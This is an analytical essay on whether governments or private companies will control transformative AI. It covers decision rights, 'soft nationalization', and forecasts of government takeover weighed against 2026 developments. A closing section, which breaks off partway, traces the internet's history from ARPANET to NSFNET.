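# Will governments or private companies control transformative AI? The argument from strategic value and the precedent of the internet

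## What it would mean for a state to control AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and the balance of power between states about as much as the industrial revolution did. This definition doesn't specify how such a system would work or how close today's models are to it. Private companies now build the most capable models, but many writers expect governments to take over. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, have both forecast that states will step in once they understand how valuable the technology is to them.

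By 2026 the question had entered ordinary political debate. In June, Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, argued against far-reaching political control of AI, with government ownership as the extreme case. In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not stay in the hands of oligarchs. The public ownership Ackerman wants is different from the government control Thierer opposes. A government could buy every AI company in the country and leave the same managers making the same decisions.

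### Who builds the models and who pays

The main frontier AI companies, meaning those that build the most capable general models, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They are private in the sense that no government owns them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 95 notable AI models from 2025, using a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Companies working alone built 87 of them and universities working alone built one. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The list is a selection, so the exact shares mean little, but companies clearly built most of the notable models.

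American AI companies also raise far more money than their government spends on AI. Stanford HAI found that private investors put $285.9 billion into them in 2025, out of $344.7 billion worldwide. That is nearly fifty times the roughly $5.9 billion that, by Stanford HAI's count, the US government spent on AI grants and contracts in 2024. The government's total over the twelve years to 2024 was about $20.4 billion. The comparison is rough, since it sets investment against grants and purchases, and the count of government spending probably leaves out secret programmes. Chinese AI companies received $12.4 billion in private investment in 2025, but that figure excludes the Chinese state's own investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

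Most of that public money went to research grants, not to buying from frontier AI companies. The grants came to about $5 billion in 2024, mainly from the National Science Foundation and the health department. Contracts and similar agreements came to $810 million, 74% of it from the defence department.

Data centres and chips cost far more. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI) expected to spend up to $828 billion on capital investment in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). US defence spending for the fiscal year was roughly $1 trillion.

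The government's share may be about to grow. In April 2026 the US defence department, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025, asked Congress for $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy" (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview*, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported a request of $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and supplying forces under attack. MeriTalk put the request for AI and joint command systems at $58.5 billion, including $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". The year before, the department had asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy together, the first time they had their own budget line (CDO Magazine, *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request*, 2025).

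Congress may not grant the full request. The $102.5 billion is part of a $350 billion package of one-time funding, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* bill moved only about $69 billion of that package into the regular budget. Even if Congress granted all $58.5 billion for AI and command systems, that would be about one-fourteenth of what the five companies planned to invest in 2026.

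### Paying, owning, regulating and deciding

Spending on a technology does not settle who controls it. The US military paid for the early research behind the internet, but private companies came to run it. Ownership can be an equally poor guide. After the rescue of General Motors in 2009, the US government held most of the company's shares but largely left its managers to decide which cars to build. Regulation can give a state considerable power over companies it does not own. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, decides whether a new medicine may go on sale in the United States.

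Deciding how a technology is used is another form of control, and a supplier can keep some of that power even after a sale. Anthropic sold its model Claude to the US government on the condition that nobody use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon disputed that condition in early 2026.

Strictly speaking, nationalization means a government taking full ownership and control of a company or industry. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a policy essay from mid-2026, argues that the word obscures as much as it clarifies, and focuses instead on who has custody of a model, who can release it and who has the final say over its use. Such powers to decide a given matter can be called "decision rights". Six decision rights cover most of what people are arguing about.

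- Whether to train a model at all. In the United States the company decides. A government could demand a permit for any training run above a certain amount of computing power.
- Who may see the model before release. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary route for companies to give the government 30 days' early access. Some AI executives reportedly now think the government expects it of them.
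- Whether to release it. This was in real doubt by mid-2026, after the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because it believed there was a way round the model's safeguards.
- Who may use it, and for what. Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, a choice it made itself.
- Who works on it. Companies hire whom they like, but people who handle secret government work need security clearances, and only the government can grant those.
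- Who gets the profits. Shareholders do, after tax.

Besides governments and AI companies, cloud suppliers could also hold these rights. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing power, alerted officials to the Fable 5 problem. A frontier AI company that trains and runs its models on a supplier's machines depends on that supplier's consent as well as the state's.

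### Soft nationalization

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, proposed the term "soft nationalization" for a government gaining control of AI step by step, through rules, contracts, access rights and shareholdings, without taking full ownership. They expected the US government to adopt whatever measure addressed its current security concern, then add another if the concern grew. They were arguing against the popular view that Washington would gather all advanced AI work into one project, as it did for the atomic bomb.

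Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen sets of such measures, most of them ranging from mild to drastic. Oversight could range from reports to government officials stationed permanently inside the company, and rules on training from disclosure to a ban. A government could require security clearances for staff, restrict their travel, or impose something like conscription. It could also buy a minority of the shares, demand a "golden share" (a special share with a veto over major decisions), or buy the whole company.

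Some analysts consider full nationalization a last resort because it would have serious drawbacks and the government could probably meet its security aims without it. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion in 2024 and had built their long-term plans around AI, so taking even just their AI divisions would have damaged the rest of their businesses. Shareholders would fight any takeover in court and in Congress. American policymakers also tended to credit private competition with the country's lead in AI, and would worry about losing that lead.

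The spending of 2026 strengthens the argument from cost against a takeover. A government that took over the leading companies would inherit building programmes that cost almost as much as the armed forces. But this spending could also lead to a takeover. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations. Cheng and Katzke noted that the US has taken over large companies to contain financial crises. It's speculative, but a state might end up owning AI companies because it had to rescue them, whatever it thought of their military value.

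A reader objected that Cheng and Katzke were treating AI like a normal industry. The reader argued that if the US government became very worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, it would get past the legal and economic obstacles, and the result would be full nationalization or something hard to distinguish from it. The reply was that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants control only over cyber operations, weapons, and what reaches China. It could have all of that while owning little or nothing and leaving commercial uses mostly alone, so on this view it is unclear what ownership would add.

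The reply seems right for any decision that lawmakers or contract lawyers can name in advance. But an owner can also make the decisions that no law or contract covers. Fable 5 looks like an example. In The Cairo Review's reconstruction, officials, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and AI companies seem to have improvised a procedure because no rule specified who should decide. A government that expects many such surprises has some reason to want ownership, or at least broad emergency powers. So the reply is more convincing for a gradual escalation than for the sudden scare the objector had in mind.

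Another reader complained that the label was too broad. Most American industries are heavily regulated, and many sell to the government, but nobody calls them half nationalized. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term did not fit the milder measures well. A stricter test would count only measures that transfer a decision right from the company to the government. A contract that lets the Pentagon overrule the company on permitted uses would count, but a contract to buy the same chatbot as everyone else, on the same terms, would be ordinary procurement.

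### One company under four arrangements

Suppose a company is planning a model that will be far better than its last one at finding flaws in software, which makes it of interest to intelligence agencies as well as programmers. Under ordinary regulation, the company must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, but otherwise runs its own affairs. If it is a defence contractor, it follows the same rules and also builds a version for the military's classified networks. If the government is a shareholder, the company has no military contract, but the state owns a tenth of its shares, with ordinary voting rights and no special powers. If it is a state laboratory, it is no longer a company, because the government has bought out the shareholders and runs the work itself.

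| Decision | Ordinary regulation | Defence contractor | Government shareholding (10%) | State laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to train the model | Company | Company; the military for versions it orders | Company | Government |
| Who sees it before release | Company, plus any regulator the law names | Company; the military sees its own version | Company, plus any regulator the law names | Government |
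| Whether to release it | Company, within the law | Company for the public version; the military for the secret one | Company, within the law | Government |
| Who may use it, and for what | Company, within the law | Company for the public version; the contract for the military one | Company, within the law | Government |
| Who is hired and cleared | Company | Company hires; government clears staff for secret work | Company | Government |
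| Who gets the profits | Shareholders, after tax | Shareholders, after tax | Shareholders, with a tenth for the government | Government |

The shareholding column is nearly the same as the one for ordinary regulation. A tenth of the shares brings a tenth of the profits and a tenth of the votes, and the other owners can outvote the government whenever they agree. In June 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the government might become a shareholder. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that each leading company give the government a 5% stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). On ordinary terms, a stake of that size would bring the government money but little influence over decisions. The terms could matter more than the percentage, since a single golden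 share with a veto over releases would give the government the power in the third row of the table at almost no cost.

When a contractor makes a separate version of its model for the military, the military has a say over that version but not the public one, as long as the company can afford to lose the contract. A frontier AI company probably could at the 2024 level of federal AI contracts, which totaled $810 million. A company that depended on military orders would find it much harder to refuse a request about its public model.

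The regulation column describes light rules that leave most choices to the company. Stricter regulation, such as a licensing law, could give the government a veto over training and release even if the company remained entirely privately owned.

Officials do not make every decision in a state laboratory either. The US government owns its nuclear weapons laboratories but hires contractors to run them, so the contractors do much of the hiring. A state laboratory would also need computers. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $4.2 billion for its own AI infrastructure, a budget line that had no funding in the two previous years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. Amazon's expected capital spending for 2026 is about fifty times that amount.

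A real company can fit several columns, and a government can take one of these rights without wanting the others. Which rights will governments probably take as AI becomes more powerful, and how will they take them? How much can we learn about this from earlier technologies, especially the internet, which began with military funding and later came under private control?

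## The argument that governments will take over once they see AI's strategic value

Many people who expect transformative AI soon also expect governments to take most of these decision rights. They make the strategic-value argument, which is that no government will leave such a technology in private hands once it sees the technology's value for security and power. People who accept this prediction disagree about whether a takeover would be good.

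### Three versions of the argument

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that governments would probably try to nationalize any project on their territory that seemed close to a "takeoff", the period in which an AI system goes from about human level to far above it. Respected scientists would come to believe that superintelligence might be near, and intelligence agencies would start watching the research groups. The government could then nationalize any project that got far enough. A powerful state might also try to get foreign projects by theft, bribery or conquest, or destroy the ones it could not get. Bostrom gave no date, and he admitted that governments might fail to notice a takeoff coming.

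Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, called this argument politically naive because it assumed that technology companies did not already have close ties to the national security agencies. It's unclear whether such ties make a takeover more or less likely, since they give the government less to gain from one but also make it easier.

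Bostrom has since proposed a different approach in *Open Global Investment*, in which one or more corporations would develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). Individuals all over the world and foreign governments could invest in them. Bostrom argues that the plan is politically realistic partly because it suits both the AI companies and the US government. Proposing it doesn't contradict the forecast that governments will take over, but the plan would only work if the US government left the companies in their investors' hands.

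"IV. The Project", an essay in Aschenbrenner's June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the US government to react to AI as it had to Covid. In late February 2020 few officials took the virus seriously, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. With AI, he thought the shift would follow a frightening demonstration, such as a model that could hack critical systems by itself.

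Under the project Aschenbrenner had in mind, the AI companies might merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the big cloud providers and the government, and work for the defence department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 review of his forecasts, described this as a call for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. That overstates it, because the project need not involve literal nationalization, and shareholders might well keep their shares. But the government would make most of the important decisions, so the project would resemble a state laboratory more than an ordinary defence contractor does.

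Seth Herd, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, makes an argument that needs fewer assumptions. In *Governments will take control of AGI before it’s ASI, right?* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), Herd pointed out that a government can control AGI without building it, because it has a monopoly on force. A longer post in March 2025 described how control might begin. A couple of officials could visit each leading company and politely ask for regular updates, adding that they would rather not involve Congress or the president. The company would agree, and the officials could ask for more as the technology improved.

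Herd thought existing laws, such as export controls on technology with military uses, would support such demands. But the legal analysis came largely from AI chatbots, and Herd claimed no expertise in law or government. Herd was also unsure whether governments would act in time to stop AGI from spreading, and whether their control would help. It would leave fewer projects that could go badly wrong, but it could also put dangerous power in a few hands and make a race with China more hostile.

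### Aschenbrenner's dates in December 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, with officials asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. His prediction looks about right, though the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended such a project in 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) noted this recommendation among other calls for deeper government involvement. In 2026 a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, according to The Cairo Review.

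The idea has supporters on the left and the right. Ackerman argued for it from the left in October. In July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) attacked Republicans for giving the government stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists.

The frightening demonstration has arguably happened too. Anthropic decided that Mythos was too good at finding software flaws for general release. By early June, the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to reports cited in The Cairo Review.

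The project has not begun, as far as anyone outside the government can tell. The leading companies have not merged, Congress has not appropriated trillions for chips and power, and the researchers still work for their old employers. The government could conceivably run the project in secret, since even Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, but it would be hard to hide hundreds of well-known researchers. The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026 that the United States was not close to formal nationalization but that soft nationalization was already under way.

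Aschenbrenner's other forecasts have done fairly well. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a review for which Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis, found that his clearest miss was on revenue. He expected AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the highest figure by March was about $60 billion. In June, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), also written with AI help, rated three of eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade.

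Aschenbrenner was clearly wrong to predict that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. The error matters for the forecast of government control because a government can't take back a model that thousands of people have already copied. He had also expected only two or three leading players, which would have made a takeover much simpler.

His main forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it could still come true. But the United States would have to go from voluntary early access to a merged national project in about two years.

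### The five premises

The argument is easier to test as a list of numbered claims. Bostrom, Aschenbrenner and Herd don't set it out this way, but a full takeover seems to need all five.

1. Powerful AI gives a decisive military or economic advantage.
2. Governments will recognise this in time to act.
3. They will then want control of the technology, and not just access to it.
4. They will be able to take control and keep the work going.
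5. The companies cannot or will not resist.

### Is the advantage decisive?

In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner states without qualification that the first country to have superintelligence could outmatch every rival economically and militarily. He thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war.

Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI improves. Bostrom imagined a project six months ahead of its nearest rival. Suppose AI takes nine months to go from human level to doing most of the work of improving itself, and another three to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12. The rival, which reached human level in month 6, would not reach the self-improvement stage until month 15, by which time the leader could have shut it down. But if the same progress took ten years at a steady pace,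 a six-month lead would be a twentieth of the distance, and probably neither project could dominate the other. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would very likely involve several projects at once.

In an online reading group on the book, KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its abilities jumped suddenly. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 1,000 times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. The Cairo Review reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects any comparison between AI chips and atomic bombs because people use the chips for video games, logistics and medical imaging. Aschenbrenner answers that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, and governments still kept the weapons for themselves.

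A better answer is that governments can care about an advantage that isn't decisive. They guard many things that would not win a war, such as stealth aircraft and codebreaking methods. A model that finds flaws in a rival's networks is valuable to an intelligence agency even if the rival will have a similar one within a year. But a modest advantage mostly justifies modest measures, such as export controls and secret contracts, rather than taking over some of the most valuable companies in the world.

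### Will governments notice in time?

Bostrom himself gave several reasons why governments might not take over. Breakthroughs in AI are hard to forecast, and bureaucracies can be clumsy. Companies may lobby to protect profitable work, or the subject may attract so much hype and controversy that officials avoid it.

Governments may be slow to act even on a correct warning. Aschenbrenner recounts that in 1939 Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter about the atomic bomb, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard. The government formed a committee, and after months of waiting the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000 for research, about $135,000 today. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months, and the full effort began only in December. Szilard thought the government's slowness had delayed the work by at least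 a year.

In 2014 Bostrom worried that AI projects would be hard to monitor because the research needed only a personal computer. That worry is less serious now because training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which use so much electricity and so many chips that a government can hardly overlook them.

Gradual progress is a harder problem for this argument. The Cairo Review predicts that self-improving AI will arrive without a single moment like the first atomic test, and notes that nobody has clearly defined when the process begins. If each model is only somewhat better than the last, there may never be a point when a takeover looks obviously necessary. But slow progress also gives officials more time to understand what is happening. In a comment on Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization*, Herd suggested that people who worry about AI had long assumed the world would not pay attention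 because they expected a sudden change, and that even a few years of visible progress would make that assumption wrong. Both points seem right, and together they make a series of small measures more likely than one dramatic step.

A government can also recognize AI's strategic value and still fail to act because its parts disagree. In late May 2026 the Trump administration pulled back an executive order on frontier models, then issued a slightly modified version in June. The Commerce Department put up a page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined its voluntary testing scheme, then took it down shortly afterwards. Even if the security agencies understood AI well, they would have to wait for the White House or Congress to consent to a takeover.

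### Do governments want control, or is access enough?

This is probably the weakest premise. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, suggests that AGI may be "intelligence on tap", which thousands of producers combine with their own tools and knowledge to make different things. Electricity is a fair comparison, since a weapons factory needs a lot of it, but the army can keep its weapons secret without owning the power stations. The reply argues that most military technologies are like this, and that the atomic bomb, Aschenbrenner's main example, is unusual.

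American policy in 2026 is consistent with this view. The Cairo Review describes the June order as "state access without formal state control". A government that sees models early, gets priority in an emergency and can veto a dangerous release has most of what its security agencies need. It also leaves the companies to pay the enormous bills and take much of the blame when something goes wrong.

Aschenbrenner thinks access would not be enough, mainly because of the risk of theft. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has in effect stolen the model. He doubts that any private company could defend itself against the full effort of Chinese intelligence, and thinks this alone is almost enough to require a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American companies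 already. If so, there is a strong case for vetting staff and having intelligence agencies guard the buildings. But the United States already imposes strict security on private arms manufacturers without deciding what else they make, so the danger of theft does not by itself justify a takeover.

He also argues that a weapon this powerful needs a proper chain of command. Private companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one, and he asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the arsenal. This is a much better reason for government control, but it applies only if AI is that powerful, so it depends heavily on the claim of decisive advantage.

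Aschenbrenner's remaining argument is that ordinary regulation would be too slow. He imagines a year in which the situation changes every week. A company's safety measurements look ambiguous, and delaying the next training run by three months would help, but new intelligence suggests that China has stolen the weights and is catching up. Regulation does seem too slow for such a decision, but that does not show that a government project would decide well, and Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that it would.

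Access also depends on the supplier's consent. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a company can sell to the military and still refuse some uses, and The Cairo Review expects the government's attitude to harden once a model becomes indispensable. For now, a government that is refused can often buy from a competitor. It would have far more reason to want control if one company pulled well ahead of the others.

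### Could a government run what it took?

A government can take over a company's shares and buildings by law, but it can't make the researchers do good work. Many of them could resign, and government salaries are far below what frontier AI companies pay. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized company in China might lose its best people or slow down under bureaucratic reporting, and so fall behind even with privileged access to the state's computers. In the United States, a direct takeover would also raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly.

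Private funding is another difference from the 1940s. At their peaks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost 0.4% of US GDP. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts that at about $100 billion a year today, roughly the planned yearly investment in Stargate, a data-centre project that OpenAI leads. The five big technology companies expected their 2026 spending to be up to eight times as much. The atomic bomb had no private investors, so the government supplied the money as well as the authority. AI companies have many investors, and some might stop investing if they expected the government to take the result.

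The contractor model avoids some of these problems, since staff would keep their employers and perhaps their salaries. Congress could also provide the money if it were frightened enough. As a share of GDP, its Covid spending in 2020 was more than 25 times the Manhattan Project's spending at its peak, although much of the Covid money went directly to households and businesses and did not pay for building anything.

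The staff may also become less important. In a footnote about whether a chief executive could use superintelligence to seize power, Aschenbrenner says AI would by then have replaced most of the company's employees. If he is right, mass resignations would seriously threaten a government takeover in 2027 but much less so some years later. This is speculative, but it means a government could become better able to run an AI project without gaining any expertise.

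### Would the companies resist?

AI companies could make a takeover slow and unpleasant. Besides lawyers and lobbyists, they have cloud contracts, energy deals and popular products that the government and much of the economy rely on. They also have ideological allies, such as Thierer of the R Street Institute, who sees the calls for political control of AI as the latest example of what happens in every technological revolution.

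None of this would help a company in a direct confrontation with its government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* compares a private company, a government project and an international consortium as possible developers of AGI, and considers the company the least likely to end up ruling the world. The company's government starts with far more hard power, and it can monitor the company and intervene by force if the company becomes too strong. Christiano similarly argued in 2014 that governments were more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than to let it steal the world's resources without serious consequences.

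But a government may prefer to avoid a fight even if it would certainly win. The companies' best protection is probably the damage a takeover would do and the delay they could cause in court. On Aschenbrenner's timetable, a two-year delay could matter.

Frontier AI companies may also choose not to resist government control. They need the government's help with chips, electricity, building permits and foreign markets, and they could use its protection against spies. Altman has reportedly suggested giving the government shares, and Anthropic offered to help it deal with the risks of models like Mythos. The Cairo Review adds that company leaders strengthen the case for state control whenever they describe their products as dangerous enough to change the balance of power.

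The companies could only partly carry out a threat to move abroad. The New Atlantis reports that technology companies are planning data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. But the United States controls exports of advanced chips, and most of the executives and shareholders live within reach of its courts. The new host state would also have its own security interests, so a company that fled one government's control might end up under another's. Individual researchers can leave much more easily, and a few dozen of the right people would take a great deal of knowledge with them.

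### If one premise fails

Each premise could fail while the others hold, and the forecast would then change in a different way.

| Premise that fails | What would probably happen instead |
|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | Governments treat AI much like aviation, with safety rules, export controls on sensitive uses and military contracts |
| Recognition in time | Companies make the important decisions during the critical period, or a crisis leads to a rushed takeover |
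| Wanting control and not just access | Oversight, priority access and a veto over some releases, with the companies still in private hands |
| Ability to take control and keep the work going | A partnership in which the companies do the work, or a takeover that sets the country's own AI back |
| No effective resistance | A bargain in which companies accept some controls in return for money, electricity or legal protection |

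The third row looks most like the United States in 2026, but a government that is content with access may not stay content. The Cairo Review describes an escalation in which the government first gains visibility through reports and tests, then gets a say over some training runs and releases, and then uses the models in its own secret operations. It seriously considers nationalization only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs.

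The same essay lists events that could each move governments more quickly from wanting access to AI to wanting control of it. A company might build a model with plainly dangerous abilities in hacking or biology, or officials might learn of a major training run too late. The armed forces might come to depend on a particular model, or China might make a breakthrough.

Some people may also expect the present arrangement to end without expecting a takeover. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, wrote that they had seen no credible account of how light regulation could remain stable, because governments would get more involved as AI became more important to armies and economies. The alternatives they described included a US national project, a world in which states slow each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, and the option they favoured, an international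 halt to frontier development. A halt would let governments decide whether anyone may train a model, but they could enforce it without owning or running an AI company.

### Putting numbers on the argument

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true and that they are independent. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. So someone could find every step of the argument convincing and still think that a takeover probably won't happen. If each premise has a 90% chance, the result is 59%. If the premise that governments want control and not just access has only a 50% chance, and the other four have 90%, the result is again 33%.

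The premises are not independent, though. If AI turns out to be overwhelmingly powerful, governments are more likely to notice, to want control, to spend whatever it takes and to override the companies' objections. Suppose a sudden shock and gradual progress are equally likely, and each premise has a 95% chance of being true with a shock and a 65% chance with gradual progress. Each premise still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is about 77% with a shock and 12% with gradual progress, which averages to 44%. It would be 33% if the premises were independent.

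Something that makes one premise more likely can make another less likely. Very fast progress makes a decisive advantage more likely but leaves governments less time to recognise it. A more valuable technology also makes the companies richer and better able to resist. If five premises each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on how they are related. Splitting an argument into more steps can also make its conclusion look unlikely, so the 33% should not be taken as an estimate.

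Aschenbrenner's forecast also differs from Bostrom's in having a deadline. A takeover is more likely over a longer period. If it had a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance of it happening within ten years would be about 65%.

Partial control is easier for a government to get than full control. To get a veto over the release of dangerous models, it needs to believe only that some models are dangerous, not that AI is decisive. It doesn't have to run a data centre or keep a research team together, and the companies have less reason to resist. Suppose there is a 95% chance that AI matters a lot for security, a 95% chance that some powerful part of the government notices, and a 90% chance that the companies give way. Multiplying these gives about an 81% chance of partial control.

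A government could also get partial control through a law, an executive order, the terms of a military contract or an informal request like the one Herd imagined, and only one of these has to work. If each had a 40% chance of producing a veto, and they were independent, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded. They are not really independent, since a government that lost interest in AI would probably stop trying all of them. Even so, someone could consistently think that a full takeover is unlikely and that a government veto over some releases is very likely.

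## How the internet passed from the US military to private companies

The history of the internet looks like evidence against the strategic-value argument. The US military came to depend on the technology, yet by 1995 private companies were running the network and the government had stopped paying for its main lines. The transfer happened over 26 years, through a series of small decisions by officials about who should pay, who should own the equipment, who should set the technical rules and who could connect.

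### A network for the Pentagon's researchers

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funds speculative research. In the mid-1960s it was paying for expensive computers at universities and laboratories that had no good way to share them. Robert Taylor, who ran its computing office, had three terminals in his room, each connected to a different distant computer. In 1966 he asked for money to link such computers, and ARPA's director found him about $1 million.

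ARPA probably wanted a network so that its contractors could communicate even though they used different kinds of computer. *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* (2001), by the legal scholars Kesan and Shah, gives this explanation. Many people believe instead that the Pentagon wanted a network that could survive a nuclear war, and *NSFNET*, Karen Frazer's final report on a later network, says the same, but Taylor and his director both later denied it. The nuclear story seems to come from Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation, who in the early 1960s designed a network for the air force that was meant to survive an attack. Baran's design cut messages into small blocks that could travel by different routes, a method now called packet switching. AT&T, which controlled nearly all long-distance telephone lines, told Baran that it would not work, and the air force never built it.

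In early 1969 ARPA hired Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), an engineering firm in Massachusetts, to build packet switches, the small computers that would pass packets of data between sites. The contract was worth about $1 million. By December the ARPANET connected the University of California's campuses in Los Angeles and Santa Barbara, the Stanford Research Institute, and the University of Utah. ARPA paid for the network and owned the switches, but it leased the lines between them from AT&T. BBN wrote the rules for the switches, while graduate students worked out many of the rules for the computers attached to them and circulated their proposals as "Requests for Comments".

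ARPA decided who could connect, and officially the network was only for government business. Kesan and Shah found that the US had 120 university computer science departments in 1979, but only 15 of the ARPANET's 61 sites were at those universities. Some commercial contractors, such as Xerox, were connected too, and it's unclear how strictly anyone enforced the rule.

ARPA did not want to run a communications service indefinitely, so in the early 1970s it offered the ARPANET to AT&T. AT&T declined, and the government did not succeed in privatizing its network until some twenty years later. In 1975 ARPA handed operation of the network to the Defense Communications Agency, which managed the military's ordinary communications. The same year, a BBN subsidiary, Telenet, opened a packet-switching network for the commercial customers that the ARPANET could not accept.

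### Open rules, and a separate network for the military

By then ARPA also had experimental radio and satellite networks and needed a way to join them to the ARPANET. In 1974 Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn published a design that became TCP/IP, the set of rules that computers on the internet still use. Each machine has an address in a common scheme and puts its data into packets that any network can carry. The computers at each end check what has arrived and resend whatever is missing. Owners could therefore join the system without rebuilding their network.

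ARPA published the specifications for TCP/IP, charged nobody for using them, and paid for a version that worked with Unix, an operating system that universities could get cheaply. Defence officials then made every computer on the ARPANET change to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. The Pentagon could order this because it controlled the ARPANET, but it had no such power over anyone else who used TCP/IP, and anyone could build a compatible network without its permission.

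Later in 1983 the Defense Communications Agency divided the ARPANET in two, partly because it feared break-ins by outsiders. Of the 113 switching nodes, 68 went to a new military network, MILNET, and 45 stayed with the researchers. Gateways passed electronic mail between the two, and the military could close them in an emergency. The later handover is much less surprising given this split, because the armed forces had already taken the part they needed, and they kept control of it and its successors.

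### NSFNET: public money and private lines

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds academic research, built the network that replaced the ARPANET. NSF had first tried to use the ARPANET. Frazer recounts that in 1985 NSF gave ARPA $4 million to connect 40 more universities, but the Defense Communications Agency did not finish the connections until 1990. By then the ARPANET was closing, and workers installed and removed some of the equipment in the same week.

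In 1985 NSF hired Dennis Jennings to plan a network for its supercomputer centres. Jennings decided that it should serve all kinds of research and have a national "backbone" connecting regional networks, which in turn connected universities. He also chose TCP/IP, which according to Kesan and Shah was the only option that no company owned.

The first backbone, in 1986, carried 56,000 bits per second and was soon overloaded. NSF asked for bids to replace it and received three that it considered technically adequate, for $40 million, $25 million and $14 million. It chose the cheapest, although that bid had not scored highest on technical quality. The winning bidders were Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, the computer maker IBM and the telephone company MCI. Their price was low because IBM was contributing $10 million in equipment and services, the state of Michigan was contributing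 $5 million, and MCI was taking $5 million off the price of its lines.

Merit managed the network, IBM supplied the packet switches and software, and MCI supplied the lines. Both companies expected to learn from the work, because IBM's large computers connected poorly to university networks and MCI had experience only with voice calls. By July 1988 the backbone ran at 1.5 million bits per second, and in 1991 the partners began upgrading it to 45 million. Habermann and Wolff told Congress in *NSF Testimony* (1992) that traffic had grown more than fifty-fold since August 1988, while the five-year cost to NSF had only doubled, to $28 million. Frazer reports that NSF paid $57.9 million over the full seven and a half years.

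That was a small part of the internet's cost. Kahin (1990), in *Commercialization of the Internet*, estimated that the backbone cost about $10 million a year, of which NSF paid less than $3 million. Campus networks cost universities perhaps seven to ten times as much each year as the backbone and regional networks together, though Kahin called these figures the roughest of estimates. Habermann, Hood and colleagues (1992), in *Management of NSF Network*, reported one regional network's claim that every federal dollar drew in $31 from states and localities. Much of this was still public money. Kesan and Shah estimated that the whole NSFNET programme cost over $200 million and that other public spending on connected networks was probably more than $2 billion.

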